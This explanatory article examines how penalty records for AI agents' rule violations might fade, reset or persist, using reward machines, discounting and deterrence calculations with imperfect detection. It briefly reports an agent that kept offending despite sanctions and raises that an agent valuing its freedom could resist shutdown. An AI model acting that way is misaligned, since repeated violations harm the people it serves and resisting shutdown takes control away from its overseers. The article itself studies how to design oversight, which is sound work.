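# Should an AI agent's past violations be forgiven, fade or stay on record?

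## What it means for an agent's penalty to depend on its past

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. It might answer a customer, query a database or pay an invoice, then use the result to decide what to do next. A *violation* is an act that breaks a rule the agent's designer has set and that someone could in principle detect.

A designer can penalise an AI agent's violation once, when it happens, or keep a *record*, which is stored information about past violations or good conduct that affects the agent's later reward, permissions or treatment. A designer who keeps a record has to decide how long an old violation should count, as credit bureaus and licensing authorities do with their records on people. The record can *fade*, losing weight gradually with time or good conduct. It can *reset*, meaning the designer erases it at a fixed time or once some condition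 holds. Or it can *persist* at full weight for as long as the agent operates.

### One skipped check under three rules

Suppose an agent sends payments, and a rule requires it to verify the account details before each one. At every step it can skip the check, which saves time and gains it 5. After a skip its record turns bad, and while the record is bad the agent loses 1 per step. In the table below, the agent skips once and then behaves. The fading record loses a tenth of its weight at each step, and the designer wipes the resetting record after ten steps. Both numbers are arbitrary.

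| Steps since the skip | Loss if the record fades | Loss if it resets | Loss if it persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's total penalty is 10 under both the fading record and the resetting record. With the resetting record, all of it falls in the first ten steps, while with the fading record about a third comes later, in ever smaller amounts. With the persistent record, the total penalty reaches 10 by the tenth step and 100 by the hundredth, and it keeps growing.

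Time is the simplest trigger for forgiveness. Under the Government of Ontario's *The demerit point system* (2021), a driver's points stay on the record for two years from the date of the offence. Good conduct can also be a trigger. *MiniRep* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents debate a question and an agent that has behaved suspiciously gets less say in the answer. Once that agent has made three clean proposals in a row, each further clean proposal shrinks its record faster than time alone would.

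### Some vocabulary from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, set out the standard model. At each step the agent is in some *state*, which is the description of its current situation. It takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and lands in a new state. Its *policy* is its rule for choosing actions: for every state, a probability for each thing it could do. The agent's aim is a policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

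$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies a reward once for every step until it arrives. The payments agent has a discount factor of 0.95, so a loss of 1 ten steps ahead counts as a loss of about 0.60 today, and a loss of 1 fifty steps ahead counts as about 0.08. Even a permanent record therefore has a finite weight. Losing 1 at every future step counts the same as losing 19 today.

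Most of the theory also assumes that rewards are *Markovian*, which means they depend only on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state). *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) calls this the key assumption of a reinforcement learning model. The payments agent's reward violates this assumption. The agent runs the check properly on two identical steps but gets 0 on one and −1 on the other, only because of something it did a while ago.

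Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns 1 for reaching an office if it picked up coffee on the way and nothing otherwise. The reward depends on both the robot's position and whether it has coffee, so the state must include that piece of history. For the payments agent, the state must include whether its record is clean or bad. If the record resets after ten steps, the state must also include the number of steps left, and if the record fades, its current weight. The next section shows how to add this history to the state with a tool called a reward machine.

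### Paying once and paying for a while

A penalty need not depend on the past. Microsoft's *ADR-0024*, a design decision for software that trains agents by reinforcement learning, subtracts a penalty from the reward at each violation, with larger penalties for more severe violations. It then rewards the next step as if no violation had happened. A critical violation ends the episode, which is one training run from start to finish, so the agent also loses whatever it could have earned in the rest of the run. The software logs every violation for auditors, but the design does not use that log to set later rewards.

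Besides reward penalties, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists other lasting consequences: a trust score based on an agent's history of compliance, the removal of capabilities (communication channels, shared memory, the right to call certain tools), and restrictions on which other agents it may deal with.

Road traffic law uses both kinds of penalty, fines and points. The European Transport Safety Council's fact sheet *Combatting Speed through Penalty Point Systems* (2008) argues for points because many speeders are not deterred by fines but fear losing their licence, and because a fine hurts a poor driver more than a rich one. Neither reason applies neatly to software. If only the total penalty for one violation matters, a designer can impose it all at once. For the payments agent, a single penalty of about 7.6 counts as much as a penalty of 1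 at each of ten steps. But a single penalty cannot increase the penalty for the next violation or let anyone else know that a violation occurred.

### Records in training and records in use

During training, a record enters the calculation of the reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy in response. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a small working example for agents built on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The training program lists everything the agent has observed in the current episode and subtracts a penalty whenever the agent sees the same thing again. Suppose every action that fails for lack of some precondition returns the same error message. Then the program doesn't penalize the first such failure in an episode but penalizes every later one, even if a different action failed. The list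 resets when the episode ends. After training, the list no longer exists, and its effects remain only in the policy.

A record in deployment instead affects how operators, customers and other agents treat the agent, since they can read it. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), a draft specification for networks of agents, combines all three rules. Each new agent starts with a trust score of 500 out of 1,000, which is then updated as a moving average of signals about its conduct. By default each new signal gets a weight of 0.1, so an old violation loses a tenth of its remaining weight with every later signal of the same type. This is the same rate as the fading record in the table, but the weight falls only when new signals arrive, so an idle agent's violations do not fade. Idle agents also lose 2 points an hour by default. The draft calls this "trust decay", and it is close to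 the opposite of forgiveness. The draft also has a reset, since a temporary revocation of an agent's identity ends automatically on its expiry date. Other revocations are permanent, since nobody may reactivate an identity whose status is "revoked". This seems slightly inconsistent with another requirement in the draft, for a manual command that takes an identity off the revocation list.

Forgiving an agent and deleting the evidence are separate decisions. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 17 — Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, an agent that fails twenty calls in a row goes into quarantine and comes out after fifteen minutes by default. A separate log links each entry to the one before it, so any later change can be detected. The agent can be back at work, with its score recovering, while the log still holds every failure.

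Other records are meant for parties that have not dealt with the agent before. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, proposes a trust score between 0 and 1, modeled on credit bureaus, that other agents read before they deal with an agent. A low score can mean fewer permissions or a human reviewer. The proposal is a draft that has not been adopted as a standard. For a purchase, Hood recommends a score computed no more than 30 seconds earlier. The issuer chooses the formula, and so decides whether a two-year-old violation still counts. Public records of this sort already exist. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a set of agent registries that went live on the Ethereum blockchain on January 29, 2026. One of the registries holds feedback that any user or agent can read.

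### Someone has to respond

A record creates an incentive only if the agent, or whoever trains or runs it, responds to it. In training, the learning algorithm responds automatically by shifting the policy toward behavior that received more reward. Deployment has no such automatic response, so the agent has to know about its record and have goals that a bad record would hinder.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) doubts that penalties deter AI agents. Agents do not by default value money or freedom, and some are indifferent to reputation, so fines, confinement and disgrace may not affect them. Giving agents such values could backfire, since an agent that values its freedom has a reason to resist being switched off. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that penalties can work because agents already pursue goals, and incentives change the advantages and drawbacks of each way to reach them. These positions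 are closer than they sound. An agent that cares only about finishing its task has something to lose from a bad record if the record affects that task, for example by taking away tools the agent needs.

The experiments so far suggest that sanctions do little to change agents' behaviour, at least when the agents merely learn of a sanction while they work. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one of the studies and kept offending. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Because nearly all the sanctions fell on a single agent, this is thin evidence about agents in general. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) has a broader test, a game in which four players each decide how many of 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. When human players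 can punish one another, contributions in the final round rise by about twelve tokens. Among language model agents, they fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens at every model size tested. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) warns designers that a penalty tuned against a perfectly calculating opponent may not influence an agent whose behaviour depends on the wording of its prompt.

The people behind an agent may respond to a penalty even if the agent does not. Microsoft's draft ties every agent identity to a named human sponsor for this reason, and *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that courts, contracts and liability still reach the organisations that run agents. A sponsor who sees a bad record can retrain the agent or withdraw it. This works less well if the sponsor can start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) studies such markets, where the agent's controller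 may bear no lasting loss.

### Three jobs for a record

A record can deter violations, give others information about the agent, and limit the harm the agent can do.

The economics of reputation has long distinguished between using a past record to learn about someone and using it to deter bad behavior. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, use the example of a client hiring a consultant. If consultants differ in talent, which they cannot change, the client studies past results to find out who has it. Suppose instead that all consultants are equally able but tempted to slack off. They keep working because they know clients will drop anyone who doesn't. In most real markets, a record of past jobs both informs clients and deters slacking.

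Limiting harm requires only a rule that connects an agent's record to what it may do. The rule works even if the agent doesn't fear the penalty and no forecast of its behavior is made public. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a scheme that caps the value of low-trust agents' transactions and makes oversight of these agents mandatory. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly, it loses access at once. ETSC calls the equivalent on the roads "selection", which means finding repeat offenders and taking them out of traffic before they cause a crash.

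Anchor shows why the jobs are worth keeping separate. Its sanctions failed to deter it, but they were still excellent evidence of what it would do next and ample grounds for blocking its actions. The jobs can also require records of different lengths. The record of a check skipped a thousand steps ago may have no further deterrent effect but still help predict the agent's behavior. If the developer has retrained the agent since, the record is very little help.

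One argument for permanence is that past violations are useful evidence. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis describe buyers who see a bad outcome, judge that the seller's poor quality is more likely to persist, and take care, which they could not do if the outcome were hidden. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a ledger that nobody can alter, so neither an agent nor its owner can erase past violations. For a given penalty per step, a permanent record also threatens the largest total loss, and the agent cannot wait for the penalty to expire. An agent also does not mature with age as a young offender might, so if its underlying model has not changed, whatever made it skip a check last year is still present.

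Records are often wrong, however, and a permanent record makes every false positive (a violation recorded against an agent that did not commit one) permanent too. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* deals with a marketplace where the only evidence is noisy and biased complaints. *Intelligent AI Delegation* raises the concern that a trustworthy agent may carry out a malicious user's instructions and take the blame. Developers also replace and retrain models, so an old violation may belong to a system that now exists only in name. Permanence also keeps a reformed agent away from work it could do well, and gives an agent less reason to try, since it can never recover its standing. ETSC lists a regulated way to win points back, through rehabilitation courses, among the requirements of a good points system.

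## Building the record into the agent's reward

If a designer subtracts a penalty for old violations from the reward but leaves the record out of the state, the penalty may have no effect.

Suppose the payments agent learns by Q-learning, one of the standard methods of reinforcement learning. For each state $s$ and action $a$, the algorithm keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ of the total discounted reward that will follow. After every step it moves the estimate some way toward

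$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a')$$

This is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. The payments agent faces the same situation at every step, a payment waiting to go out, so without the record there is only one state. Checking and skipping both lead back to it, so the second term is the same for both and only the immediate reward differs. A bad record takes 1 off that reward whichever action the agent picks, so skipping always comes out 5 ahead. A penalty of 1,000 per step wouldn't change this, because the algorithm never connects the penalty to the skip that caused it.

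Some other algorithms credit an action with all the reward that follows it in the episode, so an agent trained with them would learn that skips reduce later reward. But they still couldn't teach the agent to behave differently depending on whether its record is clean or bad.

The estimates also have trouble settling. Hyde and Santos (*Detecting Hidden Triggers*, 2024) note that Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy only if rewards are Markovian, and that otherwise the expected values have no stable solution. That requirement isn't met here because the average reward for checking depends on how often the agent has been skipping checks lately.

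Splitting the single state into "clean" and "bad" repairs all of this. Take a permanent record and an agent that otherwise always checks. Being in the bad state is worth −20, a loss of 1 now and at every later step. A skip from the clean state is therefore worth 5 + 0.95 × (−20) = −14, while a check is worth 0. (The sum comes out differently for an agent that plans to go on skipping, because it can never leave the bad state anyway. A later section deals with that.)

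The original problem, which leaves the record out of the state, is a *non-Markovian reward decision process*. It has states, actions and transition probabilities like the standard model, but its reward function depends on the whole history. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove with the first study of such rewards. The whole history is far too long to use as a state, so the practical question is how little of it the agent needs.

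### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small automaton that keeps just the part of the history that affects the reward. The simple version that Toro Icarte and colleagues define has these parts:

- a finite set $U$ of memory states, one of which, $u_0$, is the starting state;
- a set $\mathcal{P}$ of events that matter for the reward;
- a transition function $\delta_u(u,\sigma)$, which gives the next memory state when the events $\sigma$ occur in memory state $u$;
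- a reward function $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$, which gives the reward for that step.

The machine can also have terminal states, which end the episode. A separate *labelling function* $L(s,a,s')$ connects the machine to the environment by returning the events that occurred in each step, which are the step's *label*. For the payments agent the only event is "skip", so each label is either "skip" or empty.

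One step then goes as follows.

1. The agent looks at the pair $(s,u)$, the environment's state and the machine's state, and picks an action $a$.
2. The environment moves to $s'$, with the same probabilities as before.
3. The labelling function computes $\sigma = L(s,a,s')$.
4. The machine pays out $\delta_r(u,\sigma)$ and moves to $u' = \delta_u(u,\sigma)$.
5. The learning algorithm updates its estimate for action $a$ in $(s,u)$, using the reward and the new pair $(s',u')$.

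Joining the two in this way gives a new decision process whose states are pairs. Its transition probabilities are

$$p'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s,a,s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward is Markovian in this joined process. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy earns the same expected return there as in the original process, so solving one also solves the other. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, conclude that the agent can act optimally with only as much memory as the machine has.

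The drawback is a larger state space. An environment with 1,000 states and a machine with seven produce 7,000 pairs to learn about. Toro Icarte and colleagues make up for much of this increase with *counterfactual experiences*. Because the machine is known, the algorithm can compute what the same step would have earned from every other memory state and learn from all of those imagined steps at once. They prove that Q-learning with a table of estimates still converges to an optimal policy. For violations, this also lets the algorithm learn how much reward an agent with a bad record would lose by a skip, without the agent first having to acquire such a record.

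### Three records as machines

Each cell in the tables below gives the reward for the step and then the next memory state. The rewards include the gain of 5 from skipping. The first machine is a permanent flag.

| Record | Agent checks | Agent skips |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0, clean | 5, bad |
| Bad | −1, bad | 4, bad |

The second, a flag that resets after six clean steps in a row, needs seven memory states.

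| Record | Agent checks | Agent skips |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0, clean | 5, six to go |
| Six to go | −1, five to go | 4, six to go |
| Five to go | −1, four to go | 4, six to go |
| Four to go | −1, three to go | 4, six to go |
| Three to go | −1, two to go | 4, six to go |
| Two to go | −1, one to go | 4, six to go |
| One to go | −1, clean | 4, six to go |

The third machine counts up to three violations and never lowers the count. Counting would be pointless if every bad record carried the same penalty, so the machine subtracts 1 from the reward at each step for each violation counted.

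| Violations counted | Agent checks | Agent skips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, stays at 0 | 5, moves to 1 |
| 1 | −1, stays at 1 | 4, moves to 2 |
| 2 | −2, stays at 2 | 3, moves to 3 |
| 3 | −3, stays at 3 | 2, stays at 3 |

With the cap, the machine treats a fourth violation and a fortieth alike.

All three machines are tiny, but rules that sound just as simple can need much bigger ones. Each of Ontario's demerit points, for example, has its own expiry date. Suppose each of the payments agent's violations expired after ten steps, and the penalty depended on how many were still live. The machine would need a separate memory state for every pattern of checks and skips over the last ten steps, which makes 1,024. Separate records also multiply. An agent with four rules, each with its own six-step flag, has 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 memory states. (A budget of permitted violations can go into the state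 in the same way, as the section on credit for good behaviour explains.)

The designer doesn't have to write the machine by hand. In *Counting Reward Automata*, Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) use large language models to turn task descriptions into machines, and *RM-VLM* (2026) also starts from descriptions in ordinary language. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) presents a variant without a labelling function. For records as small as these, though, deciding what goes in the table is harder than writing it.

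### What a finite machine cannot hold

Suppose the designer removes the cap and penalizes the agent by 1 per step for every violation it has ever committed. No reward machine can do this. A machine with 100 memory states can't give each of 101 different counts its own state, so at least two counts must share one, and from then on the penalty is the same for both. More generally, Toro Icarte and colleagues state that a reward machine can distinguish histories only by patterns that a finite set of regular expressions can describe, and counting without limit isn't such a pattern.

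Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, identify exactly which measures of the past a finite memory can handle. They study fairness among people affected by a long series of decisions, using a "status function" that takes a history and returns a number for each person. They call the function *value-regular* if it takes only finitely many values and, for each value, the histories that produce it form a regular language, meaning that a regular expression could describe them. They prove that adding a finite memory to the state can make the function Markovian if and only if the function is value-regular.

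A violation record is also a function of the history, so the theorem applies to it directly, with one number instead of several. The three machines above meet its conditions. An uncapped count fails the first condition. A record with only two possible values can still fail the second. Suppose the agent can make up for a skipped check by running it late, and its record is bad whenever skips outnumber late checks and good otherwise. Computing this record requires keeping a running difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit.

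The fading record also fails, because no finite machine can reproduce its weights. After one skip the weight is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and it never takes the same value twice. While the agent behaves well, the machine receives the same input at every step, so it must eventually return to an earlier memory state and repeat the same loop from then on. A penalty that never rises during good behaviour must therefore stop shrinking at some point. The record has reset if the penalty stops at zero, and persists if it stops above zero, so a finite machine can only approximate fading.

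This matters less when the agent's run is shorter. Alamdari and colleagues note that in practice a run may end before memory limits become a problem, so the designer can simply store the number.

Bester and colleagues give the machine more memory by adding counters, which go up or down as events occur and never drop below zero. A counter suits penalties that add up. It could hold the number of clean steps the agent still owes. Each skip would add six, each check would subtract one, and the agent would lose 1 reward per step until the counter reached zero. Limiting the length of a run also limits the counter, which can't exceed 6,000 in a run of 1,000 steps. But every value of the counter is another state to learn about, and Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* that the added states can slow learning severely.

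Varricchione and colleagues propose adding a stack, a list where the machine reads and changes only the top item. For example, an agent that has made a chain of unauthorised changes might have to undo them in reverse order. With three kinds of change and up to 20 changes, there are more than five billion possible stacks. An agent that sees only the top item has just four cases to handle, the three kinds and an empty stack, and the top item is all it needs to choose the next repair. They also give a test for when an agent can use such a shortened view without doing worse. All situations that look the same to the agent must have the same value and the same best actions.

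### Remembering everything or discounting the past

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) makes the most direct case for forgetting. The paper is about fair allocation, where a program repeatedly hands out resources and keeps a running total of what each recipient has received. Applying the results to violations is an inference. The algebra carries over, but the experimental findings may not.

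They compare two ways to keep the total. With *perfect recall*, the program adds each new amount $u^t$ to the old total. With *past-discounting*, it shrinks the old total first:

$$Z^t = \gamma_p Z^{t-1} + u^t$$

The factor $\gamma_p$ lies between 0 and 1. It has nothing to do with the discount factor $\gamma$, which shrinks future rewards. An amount from $k$ steps ago now counts with weight $\gamma_p^k$, so if no single amount exceeds $u_{\max}$, the total can never exceed

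$$u_{\max}\,(1 + \gamma_p + \gamma_p^2 + \dots) = \frac{u_{\max}}{1-\gamma_p}$$

For the payments agent, let $u^t$ be 1 for a skip and 0 for a check, and let $\gamma_p$ be 0.9, the rate of the fading record in the previous section. The record never exceeds 10, even if the agent skips every check. A single violation loses half its weight in about 6.6 steps.

Under perfect recall the total has no such ceiling. Dividing the range of possible totals into cells of width 0.1 gives 100 cells for the discounted record, however long the agent runs, but 10,000 for the undiscounted sum after 1,000 steps and 100,000 after 10,000. (Violations come in whole numbers, so an exact count needs fewer values, but it still needs another one for every step.) Taking an average doesn't help, because although the share of steps with a violation stays between 0 and 1, updating it requires the number of steps so far,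 which keeps growing. An average also responds less to each new violation as the agent runs. After 1,000 steps, one more violation moves it by at most a thousandth. Kumar and Yeoh show that a discounted average has neither problem.

A ceiling doesn't make the discounted record finite in Alamdari and colleagues' sense, because the record can still take infinitely many values below 10. A designer can make it finite by rounding to a grid, but the rounding method affects whether a violation ever expires. With rounding to the nearest tenth, a weight of 0.4 fades to 0.36 and is rounded back to 0.4, so the violation never expires. With rounding down, a weight of 1 loses 0.1 at every step and reaches zero after ten. Neural networks don't need the grid because they can take the unrounded number as an input.

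To test their argument, Kumar and Yeoh trained a program to hand out two resources per step among ten recipients. Two of the recipients always had high needs, so a program that maximized only efficiency would always serve those two. Every program trained for a million steps, with episodes from 100 to 10,000 steps long and ten runs per setting. Programs with no memory left large inequalities. Programs with perfect recall did well in episodes of up to 500 steps but worse in longer ones, and at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than programs with no memory. Programs with a discounted memory learned fair policies at every length. They beat perfect recall in long episodes even though the scoring used the true totals over the whole episode, without discounting earlier steps.

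The best rate of forgetting depended on the objective. When the reward responded to every recipient's total, $\gamma_p = 0.9$ was enough. When it depended only on the worst-off recipient, the program got useful feedback less often and needed 0.99.

Perfect recall could still work. Training lasted a million steps, which is only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, and Kumar and Yeoh report that in some cases the weaker programs seemed to be catching up when it ended. The memory was also part of the reward as well as the program's view of the situation. One of the two objectives adds up the logarithms of the totals, so each new allocation changes it less as the totals grow. This weaker feedback could explain some of the failure.

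The case for forgetting is even weaker for violations. An allocation program adds to its totals at every step, but most agents will hopefully violate rules rarely, so even a complete count stays small. A designer can also cap the count to stop its growth without forgiving anything. A permanent flag needs only two memory states, fewer than any record that fades. Kumar and Yeoh's argument is therefore a good reason to avoid uncapped totals in long runs, but it gives little reason to prefer fading records to permanent ones.

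### When the agent cannot see its own record

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows its memory state $u$. Often it can work this out by simulating the machine, provided it knows the rules and sees everything that the labelling function uses. But suppose an auditor inspects one payment in five at random and doesn't report back. An agent that skipped a check won't know whether the auditor noticed, so it can't be sure of $u$.

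Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that this situation is equivalent to a *partially observable* decision process, where the agent sees only clues to the true state, the pair $(s,u)$. The agent can no longer have one plan for a clean record and another for a bad one. It has to act on a belief that assigns a probability to each memory state, and this belief can be wrong in several ways.

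The crudest method is to guess each event, feed the guess into the machine and treat the result as fact. One wrong guess then corrupts every later estimate of the record. Li and colleagues tested this method in a simulated driving task with a delayed penalty for running a red light. The agent had only a forward-facing camera, so it couldn't see the light when it entered the junction in reverse. Agents that relied on guesses often reversed through the red light, because it was faster and their estimate of the record didn't account for uncertainty.

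Another method keeps probabilities but treats each piece of evidence as independent. In a mining task, the agent believes that a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold. After digging there once, it puts the chance that it has found gold at 30%. After digging there again, it puts the chance at 51%, and it can keep digging until it is nearly certain. But the cell either contains gold or doesn't, so further digging there can't help. Agents trained this way repeatedly dug in the same cell. The payments agent could make the same mistake about its record. If audits are independent, three skips give a 49% chance that at least one is on record, but if the auditor has chosen one customer in five to watch, three skips for the same customer leave the chance at 20%.

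Agents with a separate model trained to predict the memory state from the whole history did about as well as agents that could see the true events. Training this model requires examples labelled with the true record, and Li and colleagues used 2,000 episodes per task. Agents with a general-purpose memory network and no knowledge of the machine made little progress.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, also find that memory networks don't reliably fill the gap. In one of their tasks, the agent must cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, so it has to remember where it went wrong. Agents without memory succeeded in 6% of test episodes and agents with memory networks in 14% to 20%. A bonus for exploring raised the best network to 63%, while two older designs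 stayed below 20%. When the researchers added a tiny penalty of 1/128 for every wrong step, the best possible policy stayed the same, but without the exploration bonus no type of agent ever succeeded. An agent that must learn by trial and error how its record affects its reward could get stuck in the same way.

Sometimes the learner doesn't know the machine and has to reconstruct it from rewards. Hyde and Santos look for *reward conflicts*, where the same action in the same situation led to different rewards. Each conflict is evidence of a hidden record. Their program looks for the smallest machine that explains all the conflicts, starting with two memory states and adding one whenever it can't find a machine that does. Given enough data, it should find the payments agent's permanent flag with two states and the six-step flag with seven. Rens and Raskin's learner instead chooses experiments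 to run and must return to the starting state between them. That's easy in a simulation, but a deployed agent can't have its record cleared before each experiment. Both approaches also require some agent to commit a violation, because the penalty can't be learned from rewards otherwise.

Noise makes reconstruction harder. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* explains that when rewards vary at random, ordinary methods find either no machine that fits or a huge one that has memorised the noise. Its solution is a *stochastic* reward machine, which gives random rewards from a fixed range. Only the averages matter for the best policy, so a skip that gains between 4 and 6 can stand in for one that gains exactly 5. But the learning method assumes that noise never hides a real difference. If the gain from skipping varies by 1 either way, the method tolerates errors of 1 everywhere,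 so it may treat a check that earns 0 and a check that earns −1 as the same and miss the record's effect. A designer who wants the agent to learn about a record this way needs a penalty that stands out from the ordinary variation in rewards.

Errors in the labels, such as false positives, are a different problem, because the rewards may be exact while the reported events are wrong. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an example in which no reward machine fits the rewards once the labels contain mistakes. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), Parac, Nodari and colleagues handle this by giving each reported event a probability. Their program looks for a machine that explains the more certain histories, and can leave a doubtful one unexplained if fitting it would make the machine too complicated. It learns a new machine when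 the agent produces a history that the current one probably can't explain. Across several noise levels, agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handwritten machines.

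## Setting the size and length of a penalty

A penalty deters a violation if the agent expects to lose more from the penalty than it gains from the violation. The formulas below assume that the agent is considering a single violation and will comply afterward. The next section covers the different calculation for an agent that plans to keep breaking the rule.

Let $g$ be the gain from the violation, $\ell$ the loss per step while the record is bad, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $p$ the probability that someone detects the violation. The loss starts one step after the violation, so the first step's loss is discounted to $\gamma\ell$, the second's to $\gamma^2\ell$, and so on. The expected loss is the sum of these terms multiplied by $p$.

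| Record | Expected loss from one violation |
|---|---|
| Resets after $n$ steps | $p\,\ell\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Fades, keeping a share $\lambda$ of its weight at each step | $p\,\ell\,\gamma/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ |
| Persists | $p\,\ell\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ |

The violation doesn't pay if this loss is larger than $g$.

The payments agent gains 5 by skipping a check, and we assume for now that the designer catches every skip. With a permanent record, the agent loses 19, nearly four times the loss needed to deter it. With a record that resets after five steps, it loses only 4.30, so it still gains by skipping. A sixth step raises the loss to 5.03, just enough to deter it. The fading record from the first section, which keeps 90% of its weight at each step, also deters the agent, with a loss of 6.55. That record could fade faster and still deter, as long as it kept at least 85.3%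 of its weight at each step.

Each later step of a penalty adds less deterrence. The sixth step adds 0.74 to the agent's expected loss, and the hundredth adds only 0.006. The first 45 steps provide 90% of the deterrence of a permanent record. But the operator may not discount the future as the agent does. In that case, if the penalty takes away a tool that the agent needs for useful work, the hundredth step without it harms the operator as much as the first.

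A larger loss per step allows a shorter penalty. If the payments agent lost 2 per step instead of 1, three steps would be enough. The size of the loss matters most when the agent is impatient. With a discount factor of 0.8, losing 1 at every future step counts as a loss of only 4 today, so no penalty of 1 per step deters the skip, however long it lasts. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent record counts as a loss of 99 today, but the shortest penalty that deters the skip is six steps.

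In training, the designer sets the discount factor. A deployed language model has no such setting to look up, and it may not weigh gains and losses this way. People often don't weigh them this way. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), students played a repeated game against a computer that they knew would punish a single defection for the rest of the game. Only 1% to 3% of them played exactly as rational choice theory predicts. A designer should therefore treat six steps as a starting point for tests.

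### Violations that go unnoticed

If the designer catches only half of the skips, the agent's expected loss halves. A six-step penalty then carries an expected loss of 2.52, and the penalty must last fifteen steps to bring it above 5. If the designer catches fewer than about 26% of skips, even a permanent record is not enough to deter skipping, and the loss per step must be larger.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study the same trade-off for people who might lie on a form, such as loan applicants. In their example, an applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or lie about assets, at a cost of 0.2. A liar who gets caught loses another 2. If the lender catches 5% of lies, lying costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. If the lender catches 40%, lying costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential.

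The applicant's choice depends only on the chance of detection multiplied by the loss. Catching 5% of lies would work just as well if the loss were 16 instead of 2. Likewise, the payments agent has no reason to act differently if the designer catches every skip and penalizes it for six steps or catches half and penalizes each for fifteen. But the designer's choice between frequent, smaller penalties and rarer, larger ones matters a great deal for an agent that has done nothing wrong.

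### Innocent agents with bad records

Suppose the monitoring system wrongly flags a well-behaved agent at 1% of steps. Under a six-step penalty, the agent has a bad record if it was flagged in the last six steps, which has probability $1 - 0.99^6$, or about 6%. If flags are permanent, the probability of a bad record after 200 steps is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%.

In *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, Qazi (2026) of the investment firm Volt Capital studies networks that pay independent providers for services such as data storage. A provider that fails an audit goes on probation until it has passed $n$ audits in a row. By Qazi's general formula, honest providers that fail a share $\eta$ of their audits spend a share $(1-\eta)^n$ of their time in good standing.

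False flags also weaken deterrence, in two ways. Since an agent that behaves may get flagged anyway, a violation raises the risk only by the gap between the two rates, $p - \eta$. If a skip is no more likely to raise a flag than a proper check, no penalty of any size deters it. A clean record is also worth less if the agent may soon lose it through no fault of its own. In Qazi's model this has the same effect as a lower discount factor, $\gamma(1-\eta)$ in place of $\gamma$. For the payments agent, the expected loss from one skip becomes

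$$(p-\eta)\,\ell\,\gamma\,\frac{1-\alpha^n}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \gamma(1-\eta)$$

With a 1% false flag rate, an agent loses 4.87 from a six-step penalty, which is no longer enough to deter it, so the designer needs a seventh step. The loss from a permanent record falls from 19 to 15.8. The table gives the shortest penalty that deters one skip at different detection rates.

| Share of skips caught | Steps needed without false flags | Steps needed with 1% false flags | Share of time an innocent agent has a bad record |
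|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 7 | 7% |
| 75% | 9 | 9 | 9% |
| 50% | 15 | 17 | 16% |
| 30% | 41 | No length is enough | – |
| 25% | No length is enough | No length is enough | – |

Poor detection therefore hurts innocent agents too, because the designer has to compensate with longer penalties. The table assumes that the monitor checks every step and misses some skips. If the designer instead audits a random half of the steps with a monitor that catches every skip in them, the false flags also halve, as Qazi points out. A penalty of sixteen steps is then long enough, and an innocent agent has a bad record 8% of the time instead of 16%. This works only if the agent can't predict which steps the designer will audit.

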